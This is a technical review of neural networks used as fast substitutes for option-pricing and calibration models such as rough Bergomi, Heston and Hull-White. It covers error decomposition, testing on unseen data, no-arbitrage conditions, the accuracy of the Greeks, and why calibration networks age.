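# Neural networks that replace option-pricing models: reliability on unseen data and the rules on model risk

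## Option-pricing models and the ways a network can replace them

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a fixed price (the strike) on a fixed date (the maturity). If a share trades at 115 on the maturity date, a call with a strike of 100 pays 15; if the share trades below 100, the call pays nothing. Exchanges list many of these plain, or "vanilla", options on the main stock indices, and their prices are public. Banks also sell exotic options, such as a barrier option that pays only if the asset never falls to a set level. Most exotics trade too rarely to have a market price, so the bank has to calculate one.

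A pricing model does that calculation. It assigns probabilities to the asset's possible future prices, chosen so that the asset's own price today comes out right, and the option's price is the average payoff under those probabilities, discounted to today. The best-known model, Black-Scholes, assumes that the asset's volatility (the yearly standard deviation of its returns) never changes. With interest rates at zero, its price for a call is

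C = S·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂), with d₁ = ln(S/K)/(σ√T) + σ√T/2 and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where S is the asset's price today, K the strike, T the time to maturity in years, σ the volatility and N the cumulative normal distribution. A rule of this sort, which turns model parameters (here only σ) and contract terms into a price, is a pricing function. A computer evaluates this one almost instantly.

Everything in the formula except σ is observable, so traders use the market price to solve for σ. For a one-year call with the share price and the strike both at 100, the formula gives a price of 7.97 at a volatility of 20% and 9.95 at 25%. If the market price is 9.95, the option's implied volatility is 25%. Repeating this for every listed strike and maturity gives a grid of numbers called the implied volatility surface. The surface is not flat, as it would be if Black-Scholes were right. *On deep calibration of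 (rough) stochastic volatility models* (Bayer, Horvath and colleagues, 2019) reports that implied volatility usually curves upwards away from the current price (the "smile") and tilts across strikes (the "skew"). In stock indices the tilt steepens as the maturity T shortens, roughly in proportion to T to the power −0.4.

### Stochastic models and the cost of calibrating them

Models in which volatility moves at random can reproduce much of this shape. In the Heston model, the variance (volatility squared) drifts back towards a long-run level but is also subject to random shocks correlated with the asset's price. In the rough Bergomi model, the variance follows a more jagged random path than the standard one, and the Hurst parameter H, a number between 0 and ½, sets how jagged it is. The Hull-White model describes how short-term interest rates move, and banks use it for options on those rates.

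Options can be priced quickly under the Heston model, using Fourier methods, because the current price and variance contain all the information that matters for the future. The rough Bergomi model lacks this property. Its variance at time t depends on a weighted sum of all past shocks, where a shock at time s has weight (t − s)^(H − ½), which grows without limit as s approaches t. No finite set of current values summarises this history, which rules out the usual grid methods. The standard alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates tens of thousands of random paths, computes the payoff on each and averages the results.

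Simulation has become faster since 2019, but it is still too slow for some tasks. In *Uncertainty and Explainability in Deep Rough Volatility*, Brigo, Huser and Leonte (2026) study rough Heston, which is related to both models but, unlike them, allows Fourier pricing in principle. They report that Fourier pricing becomes unstable for short maturities and strikes far from the current price, and that simulation still takes a prohibitive amount of computation when a task requires prices of exotic options at many parameter settings.

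Calibration is a task of that repetitive sort. A model is of no use to a bank until its parameters make it agree with the prices of options that do trade. The usual criterion is a weighted sum of squared differences: choose the model parameters θ that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ · [P(θ; Kᵢ, Tᵢ) − Mᵢ]²

where P is the pricing function, Mᵢ is the market price of option i, and the weight wᵢ is larger for options with reliable quotes (the inverse of the gap between buying and selling prices is one choice). Practitioners often put implied volatilities in place of prices. Since the minimum rarely has a formula, an optimiser proposes a θ, prices every option, looks at the mismatch, moves θ and starts again. The standard Levenberg-Marquardt method also needs to know how each price responds to each parameter, and without a formula that takes at least one more full pricing run per parameter.

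Bayer and colleagues found that pricing one rough Bergomi surface of 88 options by Monte Carlo took half a second. With four parameters, one optimiser step needs about five surfaces, or two and a half seconds. Trying a thousand parameter settings, to guard against stopping at a local minimum, would take more than eight minutes for one asset on one day. *Deep calibration of financial models* (Büchel, Kratochwil and colleagues, 2021) describes a large institution that ran its daily calibration of an interest-rate model on 72 processor cores at once. Although that model has a nearly closed-form price, the institution still used a local optimiser for lack of time.

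### What a feed-forward network is

A feed-forward neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, adds constants, and applies a fixed function called an activation function to the results. Its outputs are the next layer's inputs. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over many passes through a set of examples, to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the correct ones. The network that Bayer and colleagues used for rough Bergomi is tiny by current standards. It takes four model parameters as inputs, outputs 88 implied volatilities, and has three hidden layers of 30 units, for a total of 5,668 weights.

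A family of theorems guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a bounded region. The theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right weights, and they do not cover the network's output outside the region. *Deep Learning Volatility* (Horvath, Muguruza and Tomas, 2019) relies on a related theorem that extends the result to derivatives if the activation function is smooth. This condition matters to a trading desk because the Greeks, the sensitivities it hedges with, are derivatives of the price, and the most common activation function in machine learning has a kink, so it is not smooth.

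### Three designs

Researchers have put networks to work at three different places in this process.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward network | Model parameters, often with strike and maturity | The stochastic model's prices or implied volatilities | Prices computed with the existing slow method |
| Inverse network | A surface of implied volatilities | Calibrated model parameters | Simulated surfaces with known parameters, or past market surfaces with their past calibrations |
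| Market-trained network | Strike relative to asset price, time to maturity, often a volatility estimate | A price, an implied volatility or a hedge ratio | Observed market prices |

A forward network replaces only the pricing function. The bank picks a range for each model parameter, draws many parameter settings from those ranges, prices options at each setting with its existing method, and trains the network on the results. An ordinary optimiser then calibrates the model as before, calling the network instead of the existing method. This is known as the "two-step" approach because pricing and calibration stay separate. The network can take strike and maturity as inputs and return one value at a time, or it can take only the model parameters and return a whole grid of values, between which the bank interpolates. In another variant, *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with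 Pretrained Neural Networks* (van den Berg, 2026) trains a network to return the probability distribution of the asset's return at maturity, from which a formula gives the prices for all strikes.

An inverse network does the whole calibration in a single evaluation, which is why the approach is called "one-step". Bayer and colleagues credit Hernandez, who applied it to the Hull-White model in 2017, with reviving interest in the field. He trained his network on past market data, with the parameters from a conventional calibration as the targets, so the historical record limited the number of examples. Later work mostly trains on simulated surfaces, which have known parameters and can be generated in whatever number is needed. The network of Brigo and colleagues outputs a probability distribution over the model parameters, since several settings can fit one surface almost equally well.

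The market-trained network is the oldest of the three, dating from the early 1990s. Ruf and Wang (2020) found about 150 papers on it in their survey, *Neural networks for option pricing and hedging*. The network's output does not come from a stochastic model, though some versions rely partly on one by learning only the difference between the market price and a Black-Scholes price.

Itkin (2019), in *Deep learning calibration of option pricing models*, records Halperin's objection that a network can fit market prices directly, so using one only to fit a stochastic model with a handful of parameters is overkill. Bayer and colleagues reply that calibration to vanilla options is usually a step towards pricing something else, and that a network trained only on vanilla prices cannot price exotics. A stochastic model can, because it describes the asset's whole path. The reply is persuasive for exotics,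 but Halperin's objection still holds for a desk that only wants to interpolate between listed vanilla prices.

### Where the error comes from

When a forward network stands between a stochastic model and the market, the distance between its price and the market price splits into three parts:

market price − network price = (market price − exact model price) + (exact model price − computed model price) + (computed model price − network price)

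The first bracket is model misfit. The second is numerical error in the training prices, because the bank can only approximate its model's exact prices. The last is approximation error, the gap between the model price the bank computes and the network's price. Suppose the market price is 10.00, the exact model price 9.90, the simulated price 9.93 and the network's price 9.92. The total gap of 0.08 between the market and the network is then 0.10 of misfit, minus 0.03 of numerical error, plus 0.01 of approximation error. The parts can offset each other, so a small total is weak evidence that each part is small.

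Most published accuracy figures for forward networks measure only the network's error against the model's numerical prices. Horvath and colleagues say explicitly that they take those prices as ground truth. *Deep Learning-Enhanced Calibration of the Heston Model* (2025) describes being able to separate the network's error from the model's distance to the market as a main advantage of the forward design, and Büchel and colleagues measured the two separately for the same reason.

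Numerical error comes in two forms, and random noise is the milder one. Van den Berg calculates that if each training distribution comes from N simulated paths, the typical error in its cumulative probabilities is √(1/(6N)), whatever the model. Ten million paths give an error of about 0.00013, and halving it takes four times as many paths. His results suggest that a network can be more accurate than this, since a smooth function fitted through many noisy examples can be more accurate than the examples themselves, although he presents the error as a limit on how close any network can come to the truth. The error does limit the accuracy that a test against simulated prices can confirm.

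Bias is the more dangerous form of error because averaging does not remove it. Brigo and colleagues describe a common way of simulating rough Heston that resets negative variances to zero, which pushes implied volatilities systematically upwards, most of all when H or the starting variance is low. A network trained on such prices will reproduce the bias, and a test set from the same simulator will contain it too, so the test error will be misleadingly low.

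The split is less convenient for the other designs. An inverse network returns parameters, so measuring its pricing error requires feeding them back into the stochastic model. A market-trained network does not approximate a pricing model, so the only error to measure is the difference between its prices and market prices.

### Four kinds of unseen data

Papers on all three designs report results on "unseen" or "out-of-sample" data, and the phrase covers at least four situations of very different difficulty.

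The easiest case is a new point inside the training range, the region of parameters, contract terms and market conditions that supplied the training examples. An ordinary held-out test covers only this case. Bayer and colleagues generated 40,000 parameter settings from one set of ranges, trained on 34,000 and tested on the remaining 6,000. Van den Berg generated separate training and test sets, of about 131,000 and 32,000 settings, but spread both over the same region. Tests like these are the right way to check whether a network interpolates well, and with synthetic data they can be as large as the available computing power allows.

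Training does not constrain a network's output outside the training range, and that range can be narrower than it looks. In the rough Bergomi experiment, the variance level ran from 0.01 to 0.16, which corresponds to volatilities between 10% and 40%, and the shortest maturity was 0.1 years, about five weeks. Implied volatility on the S&P 500 index went far above 40% in March 2020, and options with a week to run are among the most traded. *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* (2025), on bonds whose holders lose money when a specified disaster strikes, takes a cautious approach and uses the network only to interpolate. Under this policy, a bank with a contract outside the range should widen the simulations and retrain the network, or go back to the slow method.

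Price surfaces that the stochastic model did not produce are a third case. The four parameters of rough Bergomi can generate only a four-dimensional family of surfaces, while a surface of 88 implied volatilities has 88 degrees of freedom, so a real market surface will almost never lie exactly in the family. This is a serious problem for an inverse network, which takes the surface as its input and so, in real use, receives inputs unlike its simulated training examples. When Bayer and colleagues tested an inverse network in 2019 on surfaces from a different model, it generalised poorly. The statistical guarantees in the 2026 work of Brigo and colleagues hold for surfaces that rough Heston itself generated. A forward network avoids the problem because its inputs are model parameters and the market surface is only the optimiser's target. The mismatch then appears as model misfit, which a reviewer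 can see.

The remaining case is later market dates, which require an out-of-time test, on dates after any used in training. Ruf and Wang found that most studies of market-trained networks split their data by date, but that some split it at random. A random split puts quotes from the same day, sometimes for nearly identical contracts, in both the training set and the test set. This leaks information from the training set to the test set, so the measured error is too low.

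Forward networks partly avoid the problem of unseen dates, because they are trained on synthetic prices, which have no dates. Bayer and colleagues conclude that such a network's performance is generally independent of changing market regimes and that frequent retraining is unnecessary. This holds only while the calibrated parameters stay inside the training range. If the market moves them outside it, the network has to extrapolate.

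### Prices that allow no free profit

Outside the training range a bank may have no reference price to hand, but some requirements apply to any set of option prices. An arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose money and might make some. A pricing method that permits one is wrong, whatever its average error, because a counterparty can trade against it. For call options on a share that pays no dividends, Itkin lists three conditions:

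- A call with a longer maturity costs more than an otherwise identical one with a shorter maturity.
- A call with a higher strike costs less than one with a lower strike.
- The price is convex in the strike, so for equally spaced strikes the middle call costs less than the average of its neighbours.

The last is the least intuitive. Suppose calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 14, 9 and 3. Each price looks reasonable, and the prices fall as the strike rises. But a trader who buys the 90 and 110 calls and sells two of the 100 calls pays 17 and receives 18, keeping 1 immediately. At maturity this position pays 10 if the share ends at 100, less at any other price, and never less than zero.

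Small errors are enough to produce such a pattern, because convexity depends on differences between prices that lie close together. Ordinary training does not penalise it. Itkin trained a network on Black-Scholes prices, which satisfy all three conditions, and found violations in both training and test data. In *Deep Local Volatility*, Chataigner, Crépey and Dixon (2020) observed that many pricing networks enforced no such conditions. They compared adding a penalty for violations to the training objective (a soft constraint) with building the network so that violations cannot occur (a hard constraint). A penalty makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. Van den Berg's 2026 design uses a hard constraint for strikes. It derives prices from a valid probability distribution at each maturity, which guarantees that they are convex and decreasing in the strike. The design does not link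 the distributions at different maturities, so the condition on maturities still needs a separate check.

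## Networks that learn a model's pricing function

In calibration, a forward network replaces only the slow computation of model prices. Bayer and colleagues' 2019 rough Bergomi experiment is a good example to follow from start to finish, because they described the set-up in full and reported the largest errors as well as the average.

### From simulation to calibration

Training starts with a range for each model parameter. The model had four in this experiment:

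- the variance level, from 0.01 to 0.16
- the volatility of volatility, from 0.5 to 4, which sets how strongly the smile curves
- the correlation between shocks to the price and shocks to volatility, from −0.95 to −0.1, which tilts the surface across strikes
- the Hurst parameter H, from 0.025 to 0.5, which sets how fast that tilt steepens at short maturities

The 40,000 settings came from uniform draws over these ranges. A bank could instead draw more settings near the values its past calibrations produced, which would concentrate the network's accuracy there.

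The authors then used the slow pricing method to compute the correct answers. For each setting, they simulated 60,000 paths, priced calls at 11 strikes (from 50% to 150% of today's asset price) and eight maturities (from 0.1 to 2 years), and converted the prices to implied volatilities. One set of paths is enough for all 88 options because a two-year path also passes through the shorter maturities. At half a second per surface, 40,000 surfaces take about five and a half hours.

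Training then looks for the network weights w that minimise

Σᵤ Σⱼ [F(θᵤ; w)ⱼ − σ(θᵤ)ⱼ]²

where θᵤ is a parameter setting, σ(θᵤ)ⱼ is the simulated implied volatility at grid point j, and F(θᵤ; w)ⱼ is the network's output there. For calibration the network weights stay fixed, and the optimiser minimises the usual weighted sum of squared differences with the network in place of the simulator. At each step, Levenberg-Marquardt changes the model parameters θ by

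Δθ = −(JᵀWJ + λI)⁻¹ JᵀWR

Here R lists the 88 gaps between the network and the market, W holds the weight given to each option, I is the identity matrix, and J records how much each implied volatility moves when each parameter moves. The number λ controls the length of the step. The algorithm doubles λ to shorten the next step when the fit improves much less than expected, and halves it after a success. With a network, software can compute J without extra pricing runs by applying the chain rule through the layers, a technique called automatic differentiation.

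Bayer and colleagues also tried a pointwise network, which takes the strike and maturity as inputs, but the grid did somewhat better. They argue that implied volatility varies smoothly and predictably across strikes and maturities, so ordinary interpolation can handle that part. Its dependence on a rough model's parameters is less well understood, so they use the network for that.

### Speed and average accuracy

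The trained network returned a surface in 14.3 microseconds, against 500,000 for simulation, which makes it about 35,000 times faster. Computing J took 47 microseconds. Trying a thousand parameter settings, which takes more than eight minutes by simulation, takes about 14 milliseconds with the network, and a complete calibration took less than 40 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The small size of the network helps. (Its 5,668 weights correspond to four hidden layers of 30 units, although the paper's text describes three.)

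Errors are relative errors in implied volatility, so an output of 20.2% against a simulated 20% counts as an error of 1%. At every grid point the average error was below 0.5% and the standard deviation below 1%, but the largest error reached 25%. These figures come from the 34,000 training settings, so they measure how well the network reproduced the examples it was trained on.

For each of the 6,000 test settings, the authors calibrated the network to the simulated surface and compared the fitted surface with the original. The root-mean-square error was below 1% for 99% of the surfaces and below 4% for the worst one. The calibration recovered the parameters less accurately, especially when H or the volatility of volatility was small.

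Part of that inaccuracy does not come from the network. The paper used the network's speed to map all the parameter settings compatible with a single surface, and found that a change in H, the volatility of volatility or the correlation can be almost cancelled by changes in the other two. A close fit to prices therefore does not determine the parameters, whichever method computes the prices.

In a companion paper of the same year, Horvath and colleagues gave the model a separate variance level for each of the eight maturities. This raised the number of parameters to 11 without changing the average or maximum error. They also replaced the grid of strikes with a grid of barrier levels to price options that pay a fixed amount depending on whether the asset touches a barrier, with average errors below 0.1% of the payout. They put the bid-ask spread on the most liquid options at about 0.2 points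 of implied volatility, or 1% of a 20% volatility. The network's average error is well below that spread, but its largest error is 25 times the spread.

### Why the average misleads

Each average covers 34,000 settings, so rare failures barely affect it. A 25% error at one grid point for 100 of those settings would raise the average error there by 0.07 percentage points.

Relative error in implied volatility also understates the relative error in price when the strike is far from the current asset price. For example, a call with the asset at 100, a strike of 120, a maturity of 0.1 years and zero interest rates has a Black-Scholes price of about 0.004 at a volatility of 20%. At 25%, a relative error of 25%, the price is about 0.031, nearly eight times as much. A relative error of 0.5% in volatility, from 20% to 20.1%, changes this price by more than 5% but changes the price of a call with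 a strike of 100 by only 0.5%.

Suppose the stochastic model puts the implied volatility of the 120 call at 25% and the network returns 20%. A desk that sells a million of these calls at the network's price collects about 4,000 for options that the stochastic model values at about 31,000. The loss is small relative to the underlying shares, which are worth 100 million, but counterparties will tend to buy the strikes that the desk has underpriced.

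The large errors in the rough Bergomi experiment occurred in this region of short maturities and far strikes. Bayer and colleagues describe them as consistent with the Monte Carlo error in the training prices, and a simple calculation supports this. If volatility were constant at 20%, the asset would have about a 0.18% chance of ending above 120 after 0.1 years, so about 107 of the 60,000 paths would produce a payoff. For a strike of 130 the expected number is below one, and the grid extends to 150. More paths reach these strikes under rough Bergomi because its volatility can rise, but for many settings the prices at the corners of the grid still depend on only a few paths.

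The experiment cannot separate errors caused by noisy reference prices from errors caused by a poor fit, because the reference prices came from the same simulator with the same number of paths. Pricing the worst points again with many more paths would separate the two.

### Measuring error against simulation noise

By 2026, van den Berg could make that separation much more cleanly. His network imitates the GJR-GARCH model, in which variance evolves in discrete steps:

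σₜ² = ω + α·εₜ₋₁² + γ·εₜ₋₁² (only if εₜ₋₁ < 0) + β·σₜ₋₁²

where ε is the unexpected part of the return. The γ term makes volatility rise more after a fall than after an equal gain. The network's error on the test set was 0.000138 in cumulative probabilities, or 1.07 times the simulation noise at ten million paths per setting.

He treats the squared test error as the sum of four squared parts: noise in the simulated targets, a network too small for the task, too few parameter settings, and random variation left over from the training algorithm. On that assumption, everything except noise amounts to about 0.00005. Each part also has its own symptom. When he trained on only 1,000 settings, the training error was 0.6 times the noise level and the test error was 5.5 times, which means the network had fitted the noise. With 131,000 settings, both errors were close to the noise level. A bank can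 run the same comparison on any network it trains on simulated prices.

Errors were largest at maturities of one to three steps and when persistence, the share of a shock to variance that survives into the next step, was high. In these regions the average error was up to 1.7 times the noise level, and the 99th percentile was four to six times that level. Adding an input that stretches out the high-persistence region halved the overall error in one test. But the training range stops at a persistence of 0.95, and estimates from daily stock returns are often higher, so real data can fall just outside the range, next to the region that is already hardest to fit.

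The paper's title promises bounded errors. The bound concerns two call prices C₁ and C₂ that come from different distributions of the log-return x, with cumulative probabilities G₁ and G₂:

|C₁(K) − C₂(K)| ≤ e^(−rT) · F₀ · ∫ eˣ |G₁(x) − G₂(x)| dx

where F₀ is the forward price of the asset and r the interest rate. Van den Berg then replaces the integral with a constant times the error in G, but gives no value for the constant. That is a real gap, because eˣ grows without limit and tiny errors far out in the upper tail can count for a lot. The model's shocks follow a Student-t distribution, whose tail is so heavy that the average of eˣ is infinite. Simulated prices have a finite average only because the simulator cuts off the most extreme shocks.

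The network is also weakest in the tails. It represents the return distribution as a mixture of normal distributions, whose tails are thinner than the model's, and its error spikes in roughly the outermost 0.5% at each end. Van den Berg considers this negligible for pricing, which is reasonable for most options. But the call with a strike of 120 in the earlier example pays off in only 0.18% of cases, so its entire price comes from the region where the error spikes.

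### Between grid points and beyond the training range

Contract terms also have a training range, and a grid network covers only isolated points within it. To calibrate, a bank has to interpolate market quotes onto the grid, then interpolate back to the options that actually trade. Horvath and colleagues considered this routine because users can make the grid as fine as they like and fill the gaps with standard splines.

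Baschetti, Bormetti and Rossi (2024), in *Deep calibration with random grids*, found that the choice of grid can distort the calibrated parameters. The 2019 grid uses the same 11 strikes at every maturity, although the typical size of a price move grows with the square root of time. Baschetti and his co-authors instead use strikes from 1 − 0.55√T to 1 + 0.30√T times the asset price. At 0.1 years, the shortest maturity on the 2019 grid, that range is about 83 to 109 for an asset priced at 100, and only two of the 11 strikes fall inside it. The 2019 grid also omits shorter maturities, where roughness has its clearest effect on prices.

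To measure the consequences, they generated 1,000 surfaces from the rough Heston model with known parameters and tried to recover H. With the fixed grid, the standard deviation of the error was three times as large as with their own method. For S&P 500 options on 16 March 2021, the fixed grid produced an H of 0.010, against 0.093 for a grid with shorter maturities and a strike range that widens with time, and 0.081 for their own method. Even when they used the exact pricing function for the final prices, the smile at very short maturities was too steep, because the fixed grid had already distorted the parameters.

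To fix this, they give every parameter setting its own random grid. For each setting they draw 11 maturities, one from each of 11 consecutive intervals between 0.003 and 2.5 years, and then 13 strikes for each maturity, most of them near the current price. The network trains on these options one at a time, with the strike and maturity as inputs, so it can calibrate directly to market quotes. When each setting came with a single option, the network stopped improving after about half a million examples, whereas training on whole smiles kept reducing the error.

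This removes the gaps, but the network still cannot price options outside its band of strikes. At 0.1 years the band runs from 83 to 109, which excludes the 120 call. Baschetti and colleagues reply that options outside the band are mostly illiquid and would be left out anyway. That is reasonable for calibration, but a bank that sold a call near the current price still has to value it if the market then falls sharply.

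For model parameters, the network's behaviour outside the training range depends mostly on its activation function. Bayer and colleagues used one that equals x for positive inputs and flattens out towards −1 for negative ones. Far from the training examples, each unit sits on either a straight or a flat stretch, so the output continues in nearly a straight line, but implied volatility does not. If variance were constant, implied volatility would be its square root. Extending the square root in a straight line from the top of the training range (a variance of 0.16, or a volatility of 40%) to a variance of 0.64 gives a volatility of 100% instead of the correct 80%. A real network could be further off, since its slope at the edge is uncertain. The optimiser therefore needs limits that keep it inside the training range. If a calibrated parameter lands on a limit, the market may have moved outside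 that range.

Accuracy can also fall just inside the edge of the training range, where a point has training examples on only one side. *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* (2025) reports comparable accuracy near the boundary. Its networks learned from 600,000 simulated prices for each of two loss distributions, with maturities from 90 to 720 days and loss thresholds from 7 to 13 billion dollars. The average absolute error was about 0.003 of face value. Prices always moved in the right direction as the disaster rate, threshold and interest rate varied over dense grids that extended outside the training range, but this does not show that prices outside that range were accurate.

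The study's benchmarks contain a more worrying discrepancy. For a two-year bond with eight coupons, under one of the loss distributions, simulation gives a price of 0.378 and the network 0.382, while a numerical solver for the model's pricing equation gives 0.315. Simulation and the solver differ by 0.064, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.032 or more, over ten times the network's average error. A test against simulated prices cannot detect this discrepancy.

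In the same study, simulating the training prices took 24 hours for one loss distribution, and choosing and training the network took another eight. Simulation takes 221 seconds to price a thousand one-year bonds with four coupons, so on these figures the network saves time only after computing about half a million prices.

### Accurate prices with inaccurate Greeks

A network can match prices closely and still get their slopes wrong. Suppose its price for a one-year call equals the model's price plus a ripple of 0.01·sin(2S), where S is the asset price. The price is never wrong by more than 0.01. But differentiating the ripple gives an error of up to 0.02 in delta, the sensitivity of the option's price to the asset price, and differentiating again gives an error of up to 0.04 in gamma, the sensitivity of delta to the asset price. For a call with a strike of 100, an asset price of 100 and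 a volatility of 20%, the true delta is about 0.54 and the true gamma about 0.02. The delta is still usable, but the gamma error can be twice gamma itself, large enough to give it the wrong sign.

Grid networks have an additional difficulty, because the asset price is not one of their inputs. In rough Bergomi and Heston, doubling both the asset price and the strike doubles the price of a call, which implies

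delta = (C − K·∂C/∂K) / S

The slope of the price across strikes therefore has to come from the interpolation. On the 2019 grid, strikes are 10 apart for an asset at 100, while a typical move over 0.1 years at 20% volatility is about 6, so the interpolation method largely determines delta at the shortest maturities.

Gradient-based optimisers use a model's sensitivities to its parameters to choose each step of a calibration. Horvath and colleagues calibrated rough Bergomi to S&P 500 options from 2010 to early 2019, once with Levenberg-Marquardt, which is gradient-based, and once with a slower optimiser that uses no derivatives. The slower one found better fits. They took this as a sign that the network's first derivatives might not be precise enough, but did not settle the question. Automatic differentiation cannot rule this out, because it gives exact derivatives of the network, which can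 still differ from those of the stochastic model.

For a hedging desk, the cost of a wrong delta can exceed the cost of a wrong price. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance*, proves that the typical error of a continuously adjusted hedge is at most the initial price error plus

√( E ∫ S² σ² (Δ − Δ̂)² dt )

where Δ is the true delta, Δ̂ is the network's, and E is the average over possible paths. With an asset near 100, a volatility of 20% and a delta error of 0.064 lasting for a year, this term is about 1.3. Real desks adjust their hedges at intervals, and between adjustments the correct delta drifts at a rate set by gamma. His bound for that case has a further term that depends on the network's gamma and shrinks with the square root of the interval.

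The remedy he studies is to train on derivatives as well as prices. The training objective becomes

(price error)² + λ · [(delta error)² + (vega error)²]

with each error scaled by its typical size. Vega is the sensitivity to volatility, and λ here sets how much the derivatives count. For a simulated model, the correct derivatives can come from differentiating the simulation itself, an approach that he traces in finance to work by Huge and Savine in 2020. He tested the idea on Black-Scholes, where exact derivatives are available, by training pairs of networks from eight random starts on only 1,200 examples each. These are the average errors on 2,000 unseen examples:

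| Quantity | Trained on prices only | Trained on prices, delta and vega | Average change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.358 | 0.301 | 15% lower |
| Delta | 0.075 | 0.064 | 15% lower |
| Vega | 2.83 | 1.66 | 41% lower |
| Gamma (not trained on) | 0.0197 | 0.0179 | 5% lower |

Delta and vega improved in all eight runs, and the price improved in seven. Vega improved most because the network already learns a good deal about delta from prices alone. Gamma improved slightly on average, but this gain is not dependable, since the change in error ranged from a 73% increase to a 48% decrease across runs. The results are also sensitive to λ, which he set at 0.003 after comparing several values on a single run. At 0.05, the vega error in that run was still lower than with prices alone, but the gamma error was three times as high.

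Gamma did improve reliably in a simpler type of network, whose inner weights stay at random values while training adjusts only the final layer. For the Heston model, training such a network on derivatives cut the error in the sensitivity to the starting variance by 70% and the error in gamma by 17%, although gamma was not a training target. Noguer i Alonso attributes the difference to flexibility. In the simpler network, the same few adjustable weights determine the price and all its derivatives, so correcting one tends to correct the others. A fully trained network is more flexible, so it can match the slopes at the training points and still have the wrong curvature between them. Training on derivatives does not enforce the no-arbitrage conditions either. In a further experiment, about a fifth of the points on the price surface violated convexity in the strike, with or without derivative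 training. For a desk that relies on gamma, he recommends including gamma in the training objective.

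## Networks that learn the calibration itself

A forward network speeds up each step of a calibration but keeps the optimiser, while an inverse network goes straight from market quotes to model parameters. Training looks for the network weights w that minimise

Σᵤ |G(xᵤ; w) − θᵤ|²

where xᵤ is a set of quotes, θᵤ the model parameters that belong to it, and G(xᵤ; w) the network's output. This sum contains only errors in parameters. An ordinary calibration compares the market's prices with the prices those parameters produce, and that comparison is missing here.

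### Hernandez's Hull-White experiment

In June 2017, Hernandez, in *Model calibration with neural networks*, tried the idea on the one-factor Hull-White model, in which the short-term interest rate r moves according to

dr = (m(t) − α·r) dt + σ dW

Here dW is a random shock, σ sets the size of the shocks, and α sets how quickly the rate returns to its usual level. The function m(t) fits the model to today's yield curve (the interest rates for all maturities), leaving only α and σ to calibrate.

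He calibrated them to 156 sterling swaptions. A swaption is an option to enter a swap, an exchange of fixed for floating interest payments, at a rate agreed today. The 156 contracts combined 12 option maturities, from one to 20 years, with 13 swap lengths, from one to 25 years. The network also needed the yield curve, which he supplied at 44 points, bringing the inputs to 200. It had two outputs.

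His market data covered 891 days from January 2013 to June 2016. He generated training examples by choosing α and σ and pricing the swaptions, an easy calculation that produces examples with known answers. He could have calibrated the model conventionally to each day and trained on the results, but he thought he needed about a hundred times as many examples, and training on the whole history would have left no unseen data for backtesting.

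The parameters and yield curves in these examples still have to be plausible together. He produced them in five steps:

1. Calibrate the model conventionally to each day in an estimation period, and record α, σ and the remaining error on each swaption.
2. Take logarithms of the parameters, compress the yield curve into the few components that explain 99.5% of its variation, and rescale everything to an average of zero and a variance of one.
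3. Compute the covariance of the parameters, curve components and errors, which measures how they move together.
4. Draw random normal vectors with that covariance, and reverse the rescaling to get artificial days.
5. Price the 156 swaptions for each artificial day, and add the random errors to the implied volatilities.

The last step deals with model misfit. Two parameters cannot reproduce 156 quotes, so real quotes always deviate from anything the model can produce. Hernandez added errors like those of the past to make the network's inputs resemble real quotes, and found that this improved the network's performance on the estimation period.

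He generated 150,000 samples and trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 units each. He did this twice, once with a covariance estimated on data from January 2013 to June 2014 and once with an extra year of data, and tested both networks on the real quotes for the whole history.

The network took 2.5 milliseconds on average to calibrate the Hull-White model, 225 times faster than the 0.563 seconds a Levenberg-Marquardt optimiser needed. The optimiser's average excludes its slower results from before October 2013, and including them raises it to 0.864 seconds. Training the network took about an hour, as long as some 6,400 conventional calibrations, so it saves time for a desk that recalibrates constantly but not for one that calibrates this model once a day. Hernandez chose Hull-White because it is easy to calibrate, and expected the gain to carry over to models that are slower to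 calibrate.

Hernandez's networks performed well for about six months beyond the estimation period according to his results section, or six months to a year according to his conclusion. Their performance then deteriorated significantly. These are rough figures from two networks, one currency and three and a half years of data, and the second network could be tested on only 11 months of later dates.

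### Why the network aged

All 150,000 samples were synthetic days based on the estimation period. The period's averages set the centre of the samples, its variances set their spread, and its covariance determined which combinations of values occurred.

A network can fail on a combination of inputs even when no single input looks unusual. Suppose that σ and the level of interest rates had a correlation of 0.9 during the estimation period. About 3,400 of the 150,000 samples would then have σ more than two standard deviations above its average, and as many would have interest rates more than two below theirs. A sample with both would need a gap of four standard deviations between the two, about nine times the typical gap, so the training set will not contain such a sample. If the market later moves there, the network has to extrapolate, but a check on each input separately would find nothing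 wrong.

Hernandez did not consider the ageing a serious problem, because a bank can retrain the network at intervals. In his 2017 slides, also titled *Model Calibration with Neural Networks*, he retrains a network for the five-parameter, two-factor version of the model every two months on the latest year of data. For critical uses, he also suggested running a conventional calibration in parallel from time to time. The parallel calibration brings back some of the slow computation and finds a problem only on the days it runs. A faster daily check, which takes one pricing run, is to put the parameters the network produces back into the pricing function and compare the results with the quotes. This exposes a poor fit but cannot show whether a better one was available.

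He also suggested varying the correlation itself, so that the training set includes conditions that have not yet occurred. He pointed out that the samples only have to include enough examples of each condition and don't have to match how often it will occur.

Hernandez trained his network on model-generated examples, but later papers have often misdescribed the experiment. Bayer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that he trained on past market days paired with conventional calibrations, and that the price history therefore limited the number of examples. *Deep Learning-Enhanced Calibration of the Heston Model* repeated this in 2025 and gave the shortage of data as the reason for frequent retraining. Hernandez's article describes that scheme but rejects it. *DYSANOS Generative Dynamic Smooth Arbitrage-free Non-parametric Option Surfaces* (2026) describes his training data correctly.

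With this correction, a shortage of examples no longer explains the ageing, because simulation would have fixed it. Hernandez trained on 80% of his samples, or 120,000 examples, about three and a half times as many as Bayer and colleagues used for rough Bergomi. His network aged because he drew the examples from a distribution fitted to one period. A forward network would age in the same way if its training settings came from such a distribution. This is hard to avoid with interest-rate models, because both designs take the yield curve as an input and plausible curves have to be based on data from some period.

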